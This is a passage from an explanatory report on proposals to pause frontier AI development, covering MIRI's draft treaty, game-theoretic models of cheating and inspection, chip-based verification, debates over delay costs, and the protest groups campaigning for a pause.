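The most detailed version of the demand is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky also work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through the treaty's fifteen articles. Anyone could train a model with up to 10^22 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need approval, and inspectors could halt the run. Anything larger would be illegal. GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10^25 operations, so new models would have to be trained with less than a tenth of the computation used for GPT-4. People could go on using existing models.

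An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would have to agree unanimously on major decisions. The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. As a last resort, members could carry out targeted cyberattacks or military strikes on a site developing superintelligence. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the book's website, says governments will probably spread such provisions over several treaties.

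PauseAI also wants a binding treaty, but da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, call the pause a tool they would drop for a better one. They think a pause requires public support, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a ready technical plan, and the ability to act quickly when a crisis creates an opening. They argue that the belief that a pause is impossible is self-fulfilling, because it discourages anyone from trying. That is true of some people who could help, but a government that badly wants a treaty may still be unable to check whether its rival is complying.

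The treaty also has to specify when the halt ends. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for safe development. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, and are prepared for the halt to last decades.

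Finke and MIRI also differ on how much notice a government should give before withdrawing from a treaty. Finke recommends four months, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken, while MIRI wants twelve. Shorter notice makes a treaty easier to sign, because governments can leave sooner, but it gives the remaining members less time to respond.

### Whether the time would be wasted

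Amodei has argued that a pause in 2023 would have left researchers with nothing useful to study, but he acknowledges that this objection no longer applies to today's models. His reasoning suggests pausing late, when the models are most informative. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, similarly concludes that in many of the cases he models, it is best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, so waiting for the ideal moment to pause risks missing it.

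A late pause is also harder to enforce. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. If such a model existed, governments would have to monitor its use as well as the training of new models. Today's best models write most of the code at Anthropic, so they may already be close to meeting that definition. A halt that began now could be more intrusive than one that began in 2023, even though researchers would learn more from it.

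The value of a pause also depends on what companies do during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) holds that another month of waiting is worthwhile only if the protection it adds to later stages exceeds the danger of running existing models for that month. The benefit grows if a laboratory moves more of its computing power to safety research, but most of it is lost if the laboratory merely serves more customers.

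### Whether a rival would go ahead

The rival in this objection is usually China. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. China has also drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres running mostly on domestic chips, although limited chip production could delay it past 2028 (James, 2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*). Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement.

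Few serious advocates want one country to stop alone, and da Rui and Fournes say a unilateral pause would not work for long. It is harder to say whether a mutual pause would hold.

Suppose Meridian, the invented company from earlier, has one rival, Castellan. Each can pause or secretly keep training. The invented scores below combine money, influence and the chance of survival. Meridian's score comes first.

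| | Castellan pauses | Castellan trains in secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Meridian pauses** | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| **Meridian trains in secret** | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

Without inspections, Meridian does better by cheating, whether or not Castellan complies. It gets 10 instead of 8 if Castellan complies, and 4 instead of 1 if Castellan cheats. Castellan reasons the same way, so both cheat and get 4, although both would have preferred the 8 they would get if both complied.

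Under a conditional pause, an honest company can start training again as soon as it catches the other. A cheat who is caught in time then gets 4 instead of 10. If the chance of being caught in time is *q*, the average score from cheating is

4*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 − 6*q*

Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it when 8 ≥ 10 − 6*q*, or when *q* is at least one in three. The pause is then stable, meaning neither company gains by breaking it alone. If winning were worth 20 instead of 10, inspectors would need at least a three-in-four chance of catching a cheat.

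Suppose instead that Meridian comes to share Yudkowsky's view that a secret victory would probably kill everyone, and so values one at 3. Meridian would no longer want to cheat even if nobody were watching, which is Grace's point about the prize. But Castellan cannot see what Meridian believes, so Castellan would still want inspections. Changing executives' minds about the danger and building better inspection tools both make a pause more stable, and success at one reduces the need for the other.

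At the example's detection rate of one in three, cheating brings no gain on average, but a company that cheats anyway goes undetected two times out of three. If one hidden training run could end the world, inspectors need a much higher detection rate than the one that deters a rational cheat. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) gets almost the same result from a fuller model of two countries, with assumed values. In that model, a detection rate of about 32% is enough for deterrence, but a secret advance still has a 68% chance of succeeding. Gan also finds that racing remains a stable outcome even with inspections, because neither side will stop if each expects the other to race.

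One result of Gan's model is reassuring for a leading country that stops. A country six months behind would need about twelve months to catch up, because at first it makes 81% of its progress by copying the leader's ideas, and it has less left to copy as the gap closes.

### Stored-up computing power and ideas

If chips keep accumulating during a pause on large training runs, the first run after the pause could be far larger than the last one before it. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which would multiply it by sixteen in two years and by about a thousand in five. The pause would then lead to the sudden jump it was supposed to prevent. McAleese (2022) lists this "hardware overhang" in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* as one way delay could increase the danger.

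The extra chips also make cheating quicker. In Gan's example, the lagging country would need twelve months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors therefore have to work faster, which costs more. After 18.9 months, the agreement is no longer worth keeping because adequate monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to 31.8 months. The AI Futures Project's plan calls for a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040.

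Closely matched developers have even less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Stop the AI Race wants a promise among companies in roughly this position, so the promise would need fast inspections from the start.

Finke would gradually raise the limit on training instead of lifting it all at once, which would soften the jump. Governments could also cap chip production. MIRI's draft requires inspectors to monitor chip factories but doesn't limit their output. Sanders's data-centre moratorium might slow the build-up more, though only in the United States.

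A limit on computation would also leave researchers free to keep finding better methods, which is why MIRI proposes controversial restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Nobody can predict when such inventions will come, and inspectors would have little warning of one made in secret.

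### Checking a halt through chips and data centres

The hardware for training a frontier model is harder to hide than software, because training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips that use a great deal of electricity. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Under MIRI's draft, governments would first find the existing chips and move any group more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings. They would track new chips from the factory onwards. Inspectors would then check what the chips in those buildings were being used for.

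Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to do this last part:

- security features inside the chips that record what they run
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and compare it with the work a company has declared
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying by national intelligence agencies

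Each method could catch what the others miss. A company that falsified its records, for example, would still have to make them match its electricity use. The three methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The three technical methods will be easy to evade until engineers develop and test them further.

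Some simpler measures could be ready sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates jointly guarded gates, which would stop anyone from moving chips in or out unnoticed, as highly feasible within two years. Nvidia has a tool that estimates where its chips are, but it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That may be accurate enough to show that a shipment has gone to the wrong country, but not to identify the building where the chips are kept.

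David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if governments signed a treaty today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and send inspectors to confirm it. This would cut off the existing AI services that MIRI's draft is meant to preserve. Better verification tools would allow the centres to switch back on for permitted work, so the disruption caused by a halt depends largely on how good those tools are.

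### Where the checks fail

The computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, by Barnett's estimates between threefold and sixtyfold a year. Meridian's planned run of 10^27 operations is a thousand times MIRI's limit. Meridian could train an equally capable model within that limit after a little over six years at the slowest of these rates, or about twenty months at the fastest.

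The limit on unmonitored hardware would become outdated in the same way. After three years of threefold annual improvements, less than one H100 could do the work that used to take sixteen. Governments would have to inspect smaller and smaller machines, eventually including home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both impractical and morally unacceptable. Developers might also learn to split one large training run among many small sites, each below the limit.

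This is the reason for the restrictions on research, which are harder to verify than limits on chips. Scher and colleagues believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for inspectors to interview. The small number of researchers would no longer help inspectors once AI systems could do the research themselves.

Models that already exist are the hardest to control. Training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary portable drive. Once a developer has published a model, it cannot get all the copies back. A company that keeps its model private and later deletes it still cannot prove to a rival government that no copy survives. Barnett rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. A halt based on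 chips is therefore much better at preventing new dangerous models than at containing existing ones, and each capable model released before the halt begins makes it weaker.

### Who would hold the power

A pause could freeze the ranking of companies and countries, because those with the best models would keep them while everyone else would be forbidden to catch up. MIRI's draft would also give the United States and China a veto over the rules for a technology that affects everybody. Baker and colleagues warn that inspections could expose trade secrets and centralise power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that governments could misuse verification tools, and that published research on them could help people evade inspection.

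Scher and colleagues admit that a dictator could use parts of their treaty, including the tracking of researchers. They think the present course is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. That argument is much weaker if superintelligence is decades away, since the surveillance would still begin immediately.

The AI Futures Project tries to avoid locking in the current leaders' advantage. Its plan would make all AI research public and have dozens of companies around the world catch up. This would spread power more widely, but inspectors would have more sites to watch and, if Gan is right about close competitors, less time to react.

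### The lives a delay would cost

Bostrom makes the strongest case against a long delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and a well-aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because they would stop ageing. If building it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

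(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%.

The arithmetic is right, but an average ignores how the years of life are distributed. The same formula would justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. Bostrom also deliberately counts only people alive now. The formula compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it, whereas most people who want a pause want to build it later. Even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually, according to Bostrom.

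About 170,000 people die each day. Even if superintelligence would prevent every death, each additional year of a pause would lead to about 62 million more deaths, or 0.78% of 8 billion people. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.78 percentage points.

Suppose the risk today is 20%, an invented figure, and safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year.

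| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk removed in the first year | Best time to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 points | None |
| 10% | 2 points | About 9 years |
| 50% | 10 points | 4 years |

The starting risk is the same in every row, so the best delay depends on how fast safety research moves. When research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. When it is fast, most of the danger is gone after a few years. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his more detailed model, where the best delay is usually a few years and only rarely decades.

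Other assumptions can change the result. If superintelligence could prevent only half of all deaths, a year's delay would need to remove only 0.39 points of risk to be worthwhile. If extinction also counts as the loss of 80 billion people who would otherwise be born, the figure drops to about 0.07 points, and even the slowest research in the table justifies a long wait. Anyone who thinks only existing people count, and that alignment research is hopeless or nearly finished, should want to go ahead soon. Someone who cares equally about future generations can support a very long pause without believing that doom is likely.

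This calculation leaves out the possibility that a pause goes wrong. If only careful developers obeyed a halt, it would cause the same delay and might let a reckless developer take the lead.

### Whether institutions set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI will transform society, but they expect people and organisations to determine how fast. An AI might discover a drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trials would still take years. They argue that some of the industry's fiercest critics, like its executives, mistakenly treat capability as the only thing that matters, and so focus on slowing it down. Kapoor and colleagues would rather reform the institutions, for instance by finding safe ways to speed up drug testing.

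If businesses adopt AI slowly, several arguments for a pause are weaker. Workers have more time to adjust, and a halt to training would do little to protect their jobs. Altman's failed forecasts about the software industry fit this view well. Slow adoption also weakens the case for hurrying, since a superintelligence could not save 170,000 lives a day until hospitals and regulators were ready for its discoveries. Kapoor and colleagues say that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

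Their argument applies less to loss of control. Slow institutions limit what people do with AI, but they may be a weakness when an AI acts against people's wishes, because defenders need approval for changes and attackers do not.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) also says he thinks the view of AI as a "normal technology" is correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, which is what many supporters of a pause fear. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether AI agents can learn to do open-ended research without people. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly as new models come out.

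## The protest groups and how they organise

In February 2026 Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told campaigners that she agreed with them about advanced AI but needed more public support before she could act. Da Rui and Fournes, who both work for the protest group PauseAI, base their strategy on conversations like this. They think that experts have already made the case to politicians, and that politicians do nothing because their voters never mention it. The protest groups want to change that, but they disagree about whom to pressure and how.

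### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 after putting his job on hold, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Its first protest, on 23 May, was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Five members came, one with a placard reading "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable", according to *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* (Volpicelli, 2023). They chose Microsoft because it was OpenAI's main backer, but their main demand was that governments, and the European Union in particular, hold a summit on AI's risks and pause development until they were prepared (PauseAI, 2023). Britain held such a summit that November, and PauseAI protested outside it.

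For two years volunteers ran PauseAI, mostly through weekly calls and a chat server. By May 2024 they could hold protests in thirteen countries at once. Since December 2025 Maxime Fournes, who worked in deep learning for about ten years, has led a small paid team. PauseAI now has more than fifteen national groups, and about 200 people apply to volunteer each month.

The groups form a federation. Each adopts the same mission, public positions and code of conduct, and uses the name under a licence that the central team can revoke. The groups decide almost everything else themselves. A fast-growing movement attracts people who want something different, including some who might turn violent, and revoking the licence lets the central team cut them off.

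Da Rui and Fournes base their account of how protest works on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that politicians judge a movement by its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. On this view, a constituent's letter need not be well argued, because it shows that a voter cared enough to write and may remember the subject at the next election. PauseAI's Activoice tool lets supporters send their representative a personalised email in under a minute. This increases the numbers, but by Tilly's criteria such a quick email shows little commitment.

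The organisers do not expect steady pressure to be enough, so they are preparing for what the writers Mark and Paul Engler call a "moment of the whirlwind", when an event draws far more people than a movement normally has. Politicians may then agree to things they would have refused a month earlier, but only if organisers are ready. PauseAI has used its rapid-response system once, when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model.

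PauseAI's work has cost less than $600,000 since 2023, and in June 2026 it had enough money to last until October. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that $300,000 a year would keep the organisation running, about $1 million would let it grow as planned, and $3.5 million would pay for five regional organisers and its first paid advertising. Common Dreams reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to a group that supports Donald Trump. That is more than forty times what PauseAI had spent in three years.

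PauseAI's best claim to have changed a company's behaviour concerns Google DeepMind. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed PauseAI's open letter accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. Reporting on the letter established that DeepMind had not given the British government's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A couple of months later the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may well have helped secure that access, but the only evidence is the timing.

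### The British and American branches

PauseAI UK, directed by Joseph Miller, costs about £100,000 a year to run. PauseAI's central organisation could fund it only until mid-2026. PauseAI UK raised around £13,000 from individual donors in two months, a rate of about £78,000 a year.

Its organisers imagine two ways of winning. In one, 10,000 dedicated volunteers lobby members of Parliament as relentlessly as American sugar producers lobby Congress. In the other, an AI disaster short of extinction frightens millions of people, and a million of them march on Westminster. The first needs far fewer people, but they have to keep working for years.

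On 28 February 2026 the British branch helped organise a march in London from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) put attendance at more than 300 in its press release, but gives around 500 on another of its pages. The marchers wanted the heads of leading AI companies to publicly support a pause, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already done in principle.

About half of them came with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against the harm existing AI products do and for democratic control over them. Its spokesperson complained that politicians were giving AI the power to change people's lives and that "we didn't get any say in it". A third group, Assemble, campaigns for citizens' assemblies, and the day ended with a gathering modelled on one. Da Rui and Fournes say that people who had come because of present harms came to support a pause there without prompting.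 They are not neutral witnesses, but the two camps did march together, which was surprising after the quarrel over the 2023 pause letter.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders and strategy. Its founder, Holly Elmore, recalled in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election* that she began as a lone organiser, living on a grant and on donations of roughly $400 to $10,000. Late in 2024 the group received nothing in the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which pays for much AI safety work, and had money only until the end of the year (PauseAI US, 2024). The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant to the group, published in May 2026. These groups can therefore depend heavily on a single funder, and many of the likely funders belong to the AI safety world, whose methods the protesters criticise.

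PauseAI US also wants a treaty, but it expects to have most of its effect by shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians consider acceptable. A safety-testing law looks moderate if some people are demanding a treaty. At its 2026 conference in Washington, the group trained volunteers to lobby and then sent them to meet congressional staff. It told them to ask for a treaty, speak frankly, obey the law and keep following up. They also had a milder bill to offer to any office that would not support a treaty.

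### Groups that go after the companies

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 to win a permanent ban on AGI. Its members are known for blockades. The group's press release in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) claims that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. The organiser who posted the release thought a sit-in could be a nuisance to OpenAI and draw attention, but that stopping AI would need many communities acting together.

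Michaël Trazzi, who runs Stop the AI Race, previously made a documentary about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. On 21 March 2026 his group marched in San Francisco from Anthropic's office to the offices of OpenAI and then Elon Musk's xAI. The news site Decrypt put the turnout at about 200, while Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reported "dozens". A second march followed in July.

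The group's demand for a conditional pause suits a small movement because a few chief executives could agree to it quickly, without legislation. Marching past the companies' offices also brings the demand to the attention of employees, who can press their bosses to accept it.

QuitGPT, a boycott campaign that began early in 2026, asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It focuses more on OpenAI's politics, including Brockman's donation, than on superintelligence. A boycott is easy to join and hurts a company directly. But people who leave ChatGPT for Claude or Gemini are paying another frontier developer, so the campaign could punish OpenAI without slowing frontier AI development.

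### From chief executives to Congress

Irreplaceable joined this fairly small movement in August 2026. Its founders were climate activists, civil rights leaders and leaders of national unions, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Hill Heat's *AI, Climate, and the Future of Work* (2026) names its executive director as Phil Aroneanu, a co-founder of 350.org, one of the largest climate campaigns. In the same month Jon Warnow, another co-founder of 350.org, took over Humans in Control, which Vael Gates had started in January to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 election. Aroneanu and Warnow were now both working on AI full-time.

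Irreplaceable promises its supporters "a say" (public decisions about how AI is used), "a stake" (an economy that works for everyone) and "a slowdown" (no AI systems that could threaten humanity's existence). In *Our Plan*, the group aims to recruit millions of people in 2026, agree on a federal programme with its allies in 2027 and press every candidate in 2028. It wants a new president and Congress to act within a hundred days in 2029, with binding rules in force by 1 January 2030.

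Its first national test was the walkout on Tuesday, 20 October 2026. KQED reported rallies across 50 cities and campuses, with about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Their signs included "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". In Boston, students called for a national freeze and more public oversight, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026).

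In London and San Francisco, the protesters had asked chief executives to promise a pause, but in October they wanted Congress to impose one. Events in September probably explain much of this change. Amodei and Altman had both publicly supported pacing, so protesters had less to gain from another march demanding a statement from them, and Sanders and Casar had announced a bill that people could ask their representatives to support. Unions and national campaign groups also have members in far more congressional districts than Stop the AI Race does, and they have long experience of lobbying.

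The new demand has more force because Congress can punish a company that ignores the law, but it is less precise than the conditional pause. Irreplaceable's slogan, "Freeze AI Now", includes no capability limit and no condition for lifting the freeze. KQED describes a pause that would give the public and Congress time to set rules, whereas the "slowdown" on Irreplaceable's home page covers only systems that threaten humanity's existence. The invented company Meridian would have to stop its January training run if the slogan became law, but could probably continue under the home page's version.

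An American freeze would also leave foreign developers free to continue. The marches on 14 November called for an international treaty, so the movement was again asking for roughly what the five people in Brussels had wanted.

| Group | Who began it, and when | Main demand | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Joep Meindertsma, May 2023 | A treaty to pause frontier AI | Local groups, lobbying, lawful protests |
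| PauseAI US | Holly Elmore | The same | Lobbying Congress, lawful protests |
| Stop AI | Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, 2024 | A permanent ban on AGI | Blockades |
| Stop the AI Race | Michaël Trazzi, 2026 | A conditional pause by every major lab | Marches on company offices |
| QuitGPT | Campaigners against OpenAI's politics, early 2026 | Cancelled ChatGPT subscriptions | Boycott |
| Pull the Plug | British campaigners; new in early 2026 | An end to present harms; democratic oversight | Marches |
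| Irreplaceable | Climate, civil rights and union organisers, August 2026 | A freeze, then federal law | Walkouts, election pressure |

### Whether attendance is doubling

PauseAI UK's organisers say that the number of people at their protests has doubled about every seven months, though they call this estimate very rough. If it is right, small protests today would be a poor guide to the movement's size in a few years.

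| Demonstration | Reported turnout | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels, 23 May 2023 | 5 | Volpicelli |
| PauseAI UK's largest protest by about spring 2025 | Fewer than 50 | Its organisers |
| London, 28 February 2026 | More than 300, or around 500 | PauseAI |
| San Francisco, 21 March 2026 | About 200, or "dozens" | Decrypt; Republic World |
| San Francisco, 20 October 2026 | About two dozen | KQED |

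If turnout grows from *A* to *B* in *t* months, the doubling time is

*t* × ln 2 / ln(*B*/*A*)

Attendance at PauseAI protests grew from 5 people in Brussels to 150 in London over 33 months, not counting the marchers who came with Pull the Plug. It therefore doubled every 6.7 months on average, close to the seven months that PauseAI's British organisers claim. Pull the Plug brought half of the London marchers, and including them raises the total to 300 and shortens the doubling time to 5.6 months, or 5.0 if 500 people marched.

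The numbers fit the claim but are weak evidence for it. They start in Brussels, not Britain, and from a base of five, almost any later protest would look like explosive growth. The British branch's figures cover less than a year, and any doubling from adding a partner organisation can happen only once. The counts for the branch's biggest events also come from its organisers.

The American figures do not continue the trend. The October crowd at OpenAI was about an eighth of the size Decrypt reported in March, although Stop the AI Race took part in both protests. The comparison is a little unfair, because the March protest was on a Saturday, while the October one was a Tuesday walkout with rallies in many other places. If all 50 rallies had drawn two dozen people, the total would have been 1,200, four times the size of the London march. The total would have been higher if the campus rallies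 had drawn much larger crowds than the one at OpenAI.

Even if turnout kept doubling on schedule from 300 in February 2026, PauseAI UK would take about 82 months, until the end of 2032, to reach its imagined million marchers. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive by 2030 if governments did not act. This is why the organisers put so much hope in a sudden surge.

They arguably had their chance with the news of the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 and the chief executives' calls for pacing in September, but only two dozen people stood outside OpenAI a month later. Da Rui and Fournes could fairly answer that a movement has to be ready to absorb a surge, and that PauseAI was running out of money at the time.

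### What the new allies want

By October, 22 organisations were partners in the walkout, according to Irreplaceable. Only a few, such as Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race, exist because of AI. The others include the nurses' union, the climate campaigners, Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen, and youth groups such as Voters of Tomorrow and Gen-Z for Change.

The campaign page begins with warnings of catastrophe from Hubinger, Amodei and Altman, then turns to jobs, surveillance and the climate. Fear of extinction makes the campaign urgent, but most members join because of the more familiar grievances. *AI, Climate, and the Future of Work*, the announcement of an Irreplaceable event, calls the environmental and labour stories "the same" because in both a few billionaires are trying to concentrate wealth and power. People who share an opponent can campaign together without agreeing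 on what should happen to AI.

**Unions** mostly want a say in how employers use AI. In April 2026 leaders of many of the largest American unions joined Sanders to attack "AI oligarchs" and call for a fair rollout that puts workers in charge, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). This demand falls well short of a freeze. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, likewise wants AI that benefits everyone and rejects the idea that workers' rights and American competitiveness conflict.

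Some unions also stand to gain from the AI boom. At the AFL-CIO's convention in June, leaders demanded significant regulation but also saw work for their members in building data centres, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). In 2025, the American Federation of Teachers accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for an academy that trains teachers to use AI. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) described members pushing back against leaders who embrace the technology. In December, *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) still found that many unions saw reasons to support the industry.

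**Climate groups** object mainly to data centres and to the companies' political power. Sunrise's executive director, Aru Shiney-Ajay, accuses technology billionaires of taking jobs, polluting the planet and spending millions to prevent regulation. Food & Water Watch and an electricians' union could both support an AI safety law but still disagree about data centres, because Food & Water Watch wants fewer of them and the union may want the contract to wire them.

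**Students** have a more personal stake in jobs, since many will soon apply for the entry-level work that Amodei expects AI to take. The October sites included the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Brown University, along with community walkouts in New Orleans and Leesburg, Georgia. Speakers in Boston planned to cover jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety, according to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026).

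PauseAI and PauseAI US were missing from the list of partners. PauseAI has long planned alliances with artists, parents, climate activists and unions, and it worked with Pull the Plug in London. But da Rui and Fournes worry about being mistaken for people who simply dislike technology, and want no association with general anti-AI feeling. In a comment on their post, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that within PauseAI itself, about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI.

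Party politics is another source of strain. PauseAI chooses its language and allies to appeal across the political spectrum. Irreplaceable collects donations through ActBlue, the platform that Democratic candidates and progressive groups use, and Shiney-Ajay says the billionaires are sending the country "careening into fascism". Steve Bannon signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, but his followers seem unlikely to join a rally with that message.

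The most serious disagreement may prove to be over the timetable. January 2030 is a realistic, even ambitious, date for a labour or climate law, but it is far too late for someone who shares Amodei's fears about the coming year.

### The comparison with 1982

Irreplaceable took the word "freeze" from the campaign against nuclear weapons. On its walkout page, it says that experts called a nuclear freeze naive, that a million people filled Central Park on 12 June 1982, and that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". It also says that people "walked out in 1982", though the event was a march and rally held on a Saturday.

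The rally of a million people followed two years of local organising. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, wrote a short call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Supporters took it to town meetings, churches and local ballots. In the autumn of 1982, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, and the Senate rejected one that October.

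The freeze never happened. Later in May 1983, the House voted money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. That November, American missiles began arriving in Western Europe, and a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet commanders so much that many historians count it among the most dangerous moments of the Cold War. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against an opponent who supported it. The superpowers did not agree to destroy a class of missiles until December 1987.

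Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves for that agreement. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of campaigns against the bomb, argues that the freeze campaign and its European counterparts pushed Reagan away from talk of winning a nuclear war and towards negotiation. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf thinks public pressure brought the administration to arms talks sooner than it would have gone otherwise. The Central Park rally cannot have caused the talks, which opened seventeen days later, because Reagan had already proposed them in May. David Meyer, who studies social movements, stresses how politicians adopted the freeze campaign's language but turned its proposal into milder arms control. Others give most of the credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, or to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons.

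The freeze campaigners lost on their central demand but probably made more modest agreements easier to reach, so the freeze is a better precedent for PauseAI US's theory than for Irreplaceable's slogan. The campaigners also had advantages that the AI movement lacks. They could state in one sentence what they wanted stopped. Only two governments had to agree, and both already monitored each other's missiles by satellite. Irreplaceable held its walkout about ten weeks after its launch, before it had agreed on a programme with its allies.

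### The argument within AI safety

Many people who fear AI would prefer that there were no protests. Some think decisions about AI rest with a few executives and officials whom public opinion hardly influences. Others think a movement would take too long to build, or that it would become crude and partisan and make the subject toxic in Washington. Funding protests may also leave less money for research.

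Da Rui and Fournes answer with a comparison from finance, where Fournes used to work. A fund manager who loses money usually keeps the clients if everyone else lost money that year, but one who loses money alone goes out of business, even if the bet was sensible. They say politicians who worry about AI early run the same risk, and that a visible movement means they aren't alone. They admit that countries restricted human cloning without a mass movement, but argue that far more money and power depend on AI.

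Decent evidence shows that protests can influence politicians. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues studied the Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009. Rain kept people at home in some places, more or less at random, so they could compare districts that had planned similar protests. Where it stayed dry, rallies were larger, Republicans won more votes in 2010, and sitting members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each extra protester added considerably more than one Republican vote. But the Tea Party was pushing one of the two big parties in a direction it already leaned, and it brought out hundreds of thousands of people in a day.

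Technical safety research is another source of disagreement. PauseAI US refuses to work with AI companies and gives this research only cautious support, partly because it can also make models more capable. Some people in the field find this exasperating because they expect AGI to arrive whatever the protesters do, which would make aligning it the only thing that matters. The protesters reply that alignment is too far behind to catch up without a pause. Which approach is better depends on whose forecast is right. A few million dollars for organisers could be worth more than another laboratory if a treaty is attainable, but otherwise the marches mostly waste time.

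Lobbying politicians directly is an option between research and mass protest. The PauseAI Australia director, a maths teacher with no political connections, began writing to politicians early in 2025 and found that meeting them in person gradually changed some minds, because almost nobody else was talking to them about extinction. Even a group of fifty, which would make a very small march, could visit many politicians' offices.

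## Civil disobedience, hunger strikes and violence

On Saturday 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters shut and sat down outside to wait for the police. The offices were closed that day, so the blockade cannot have delayed much research. The protesters expected to be arrested and planned to use their trial to talk about the risk of human extinction from AI.

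### Why break the law on purpose

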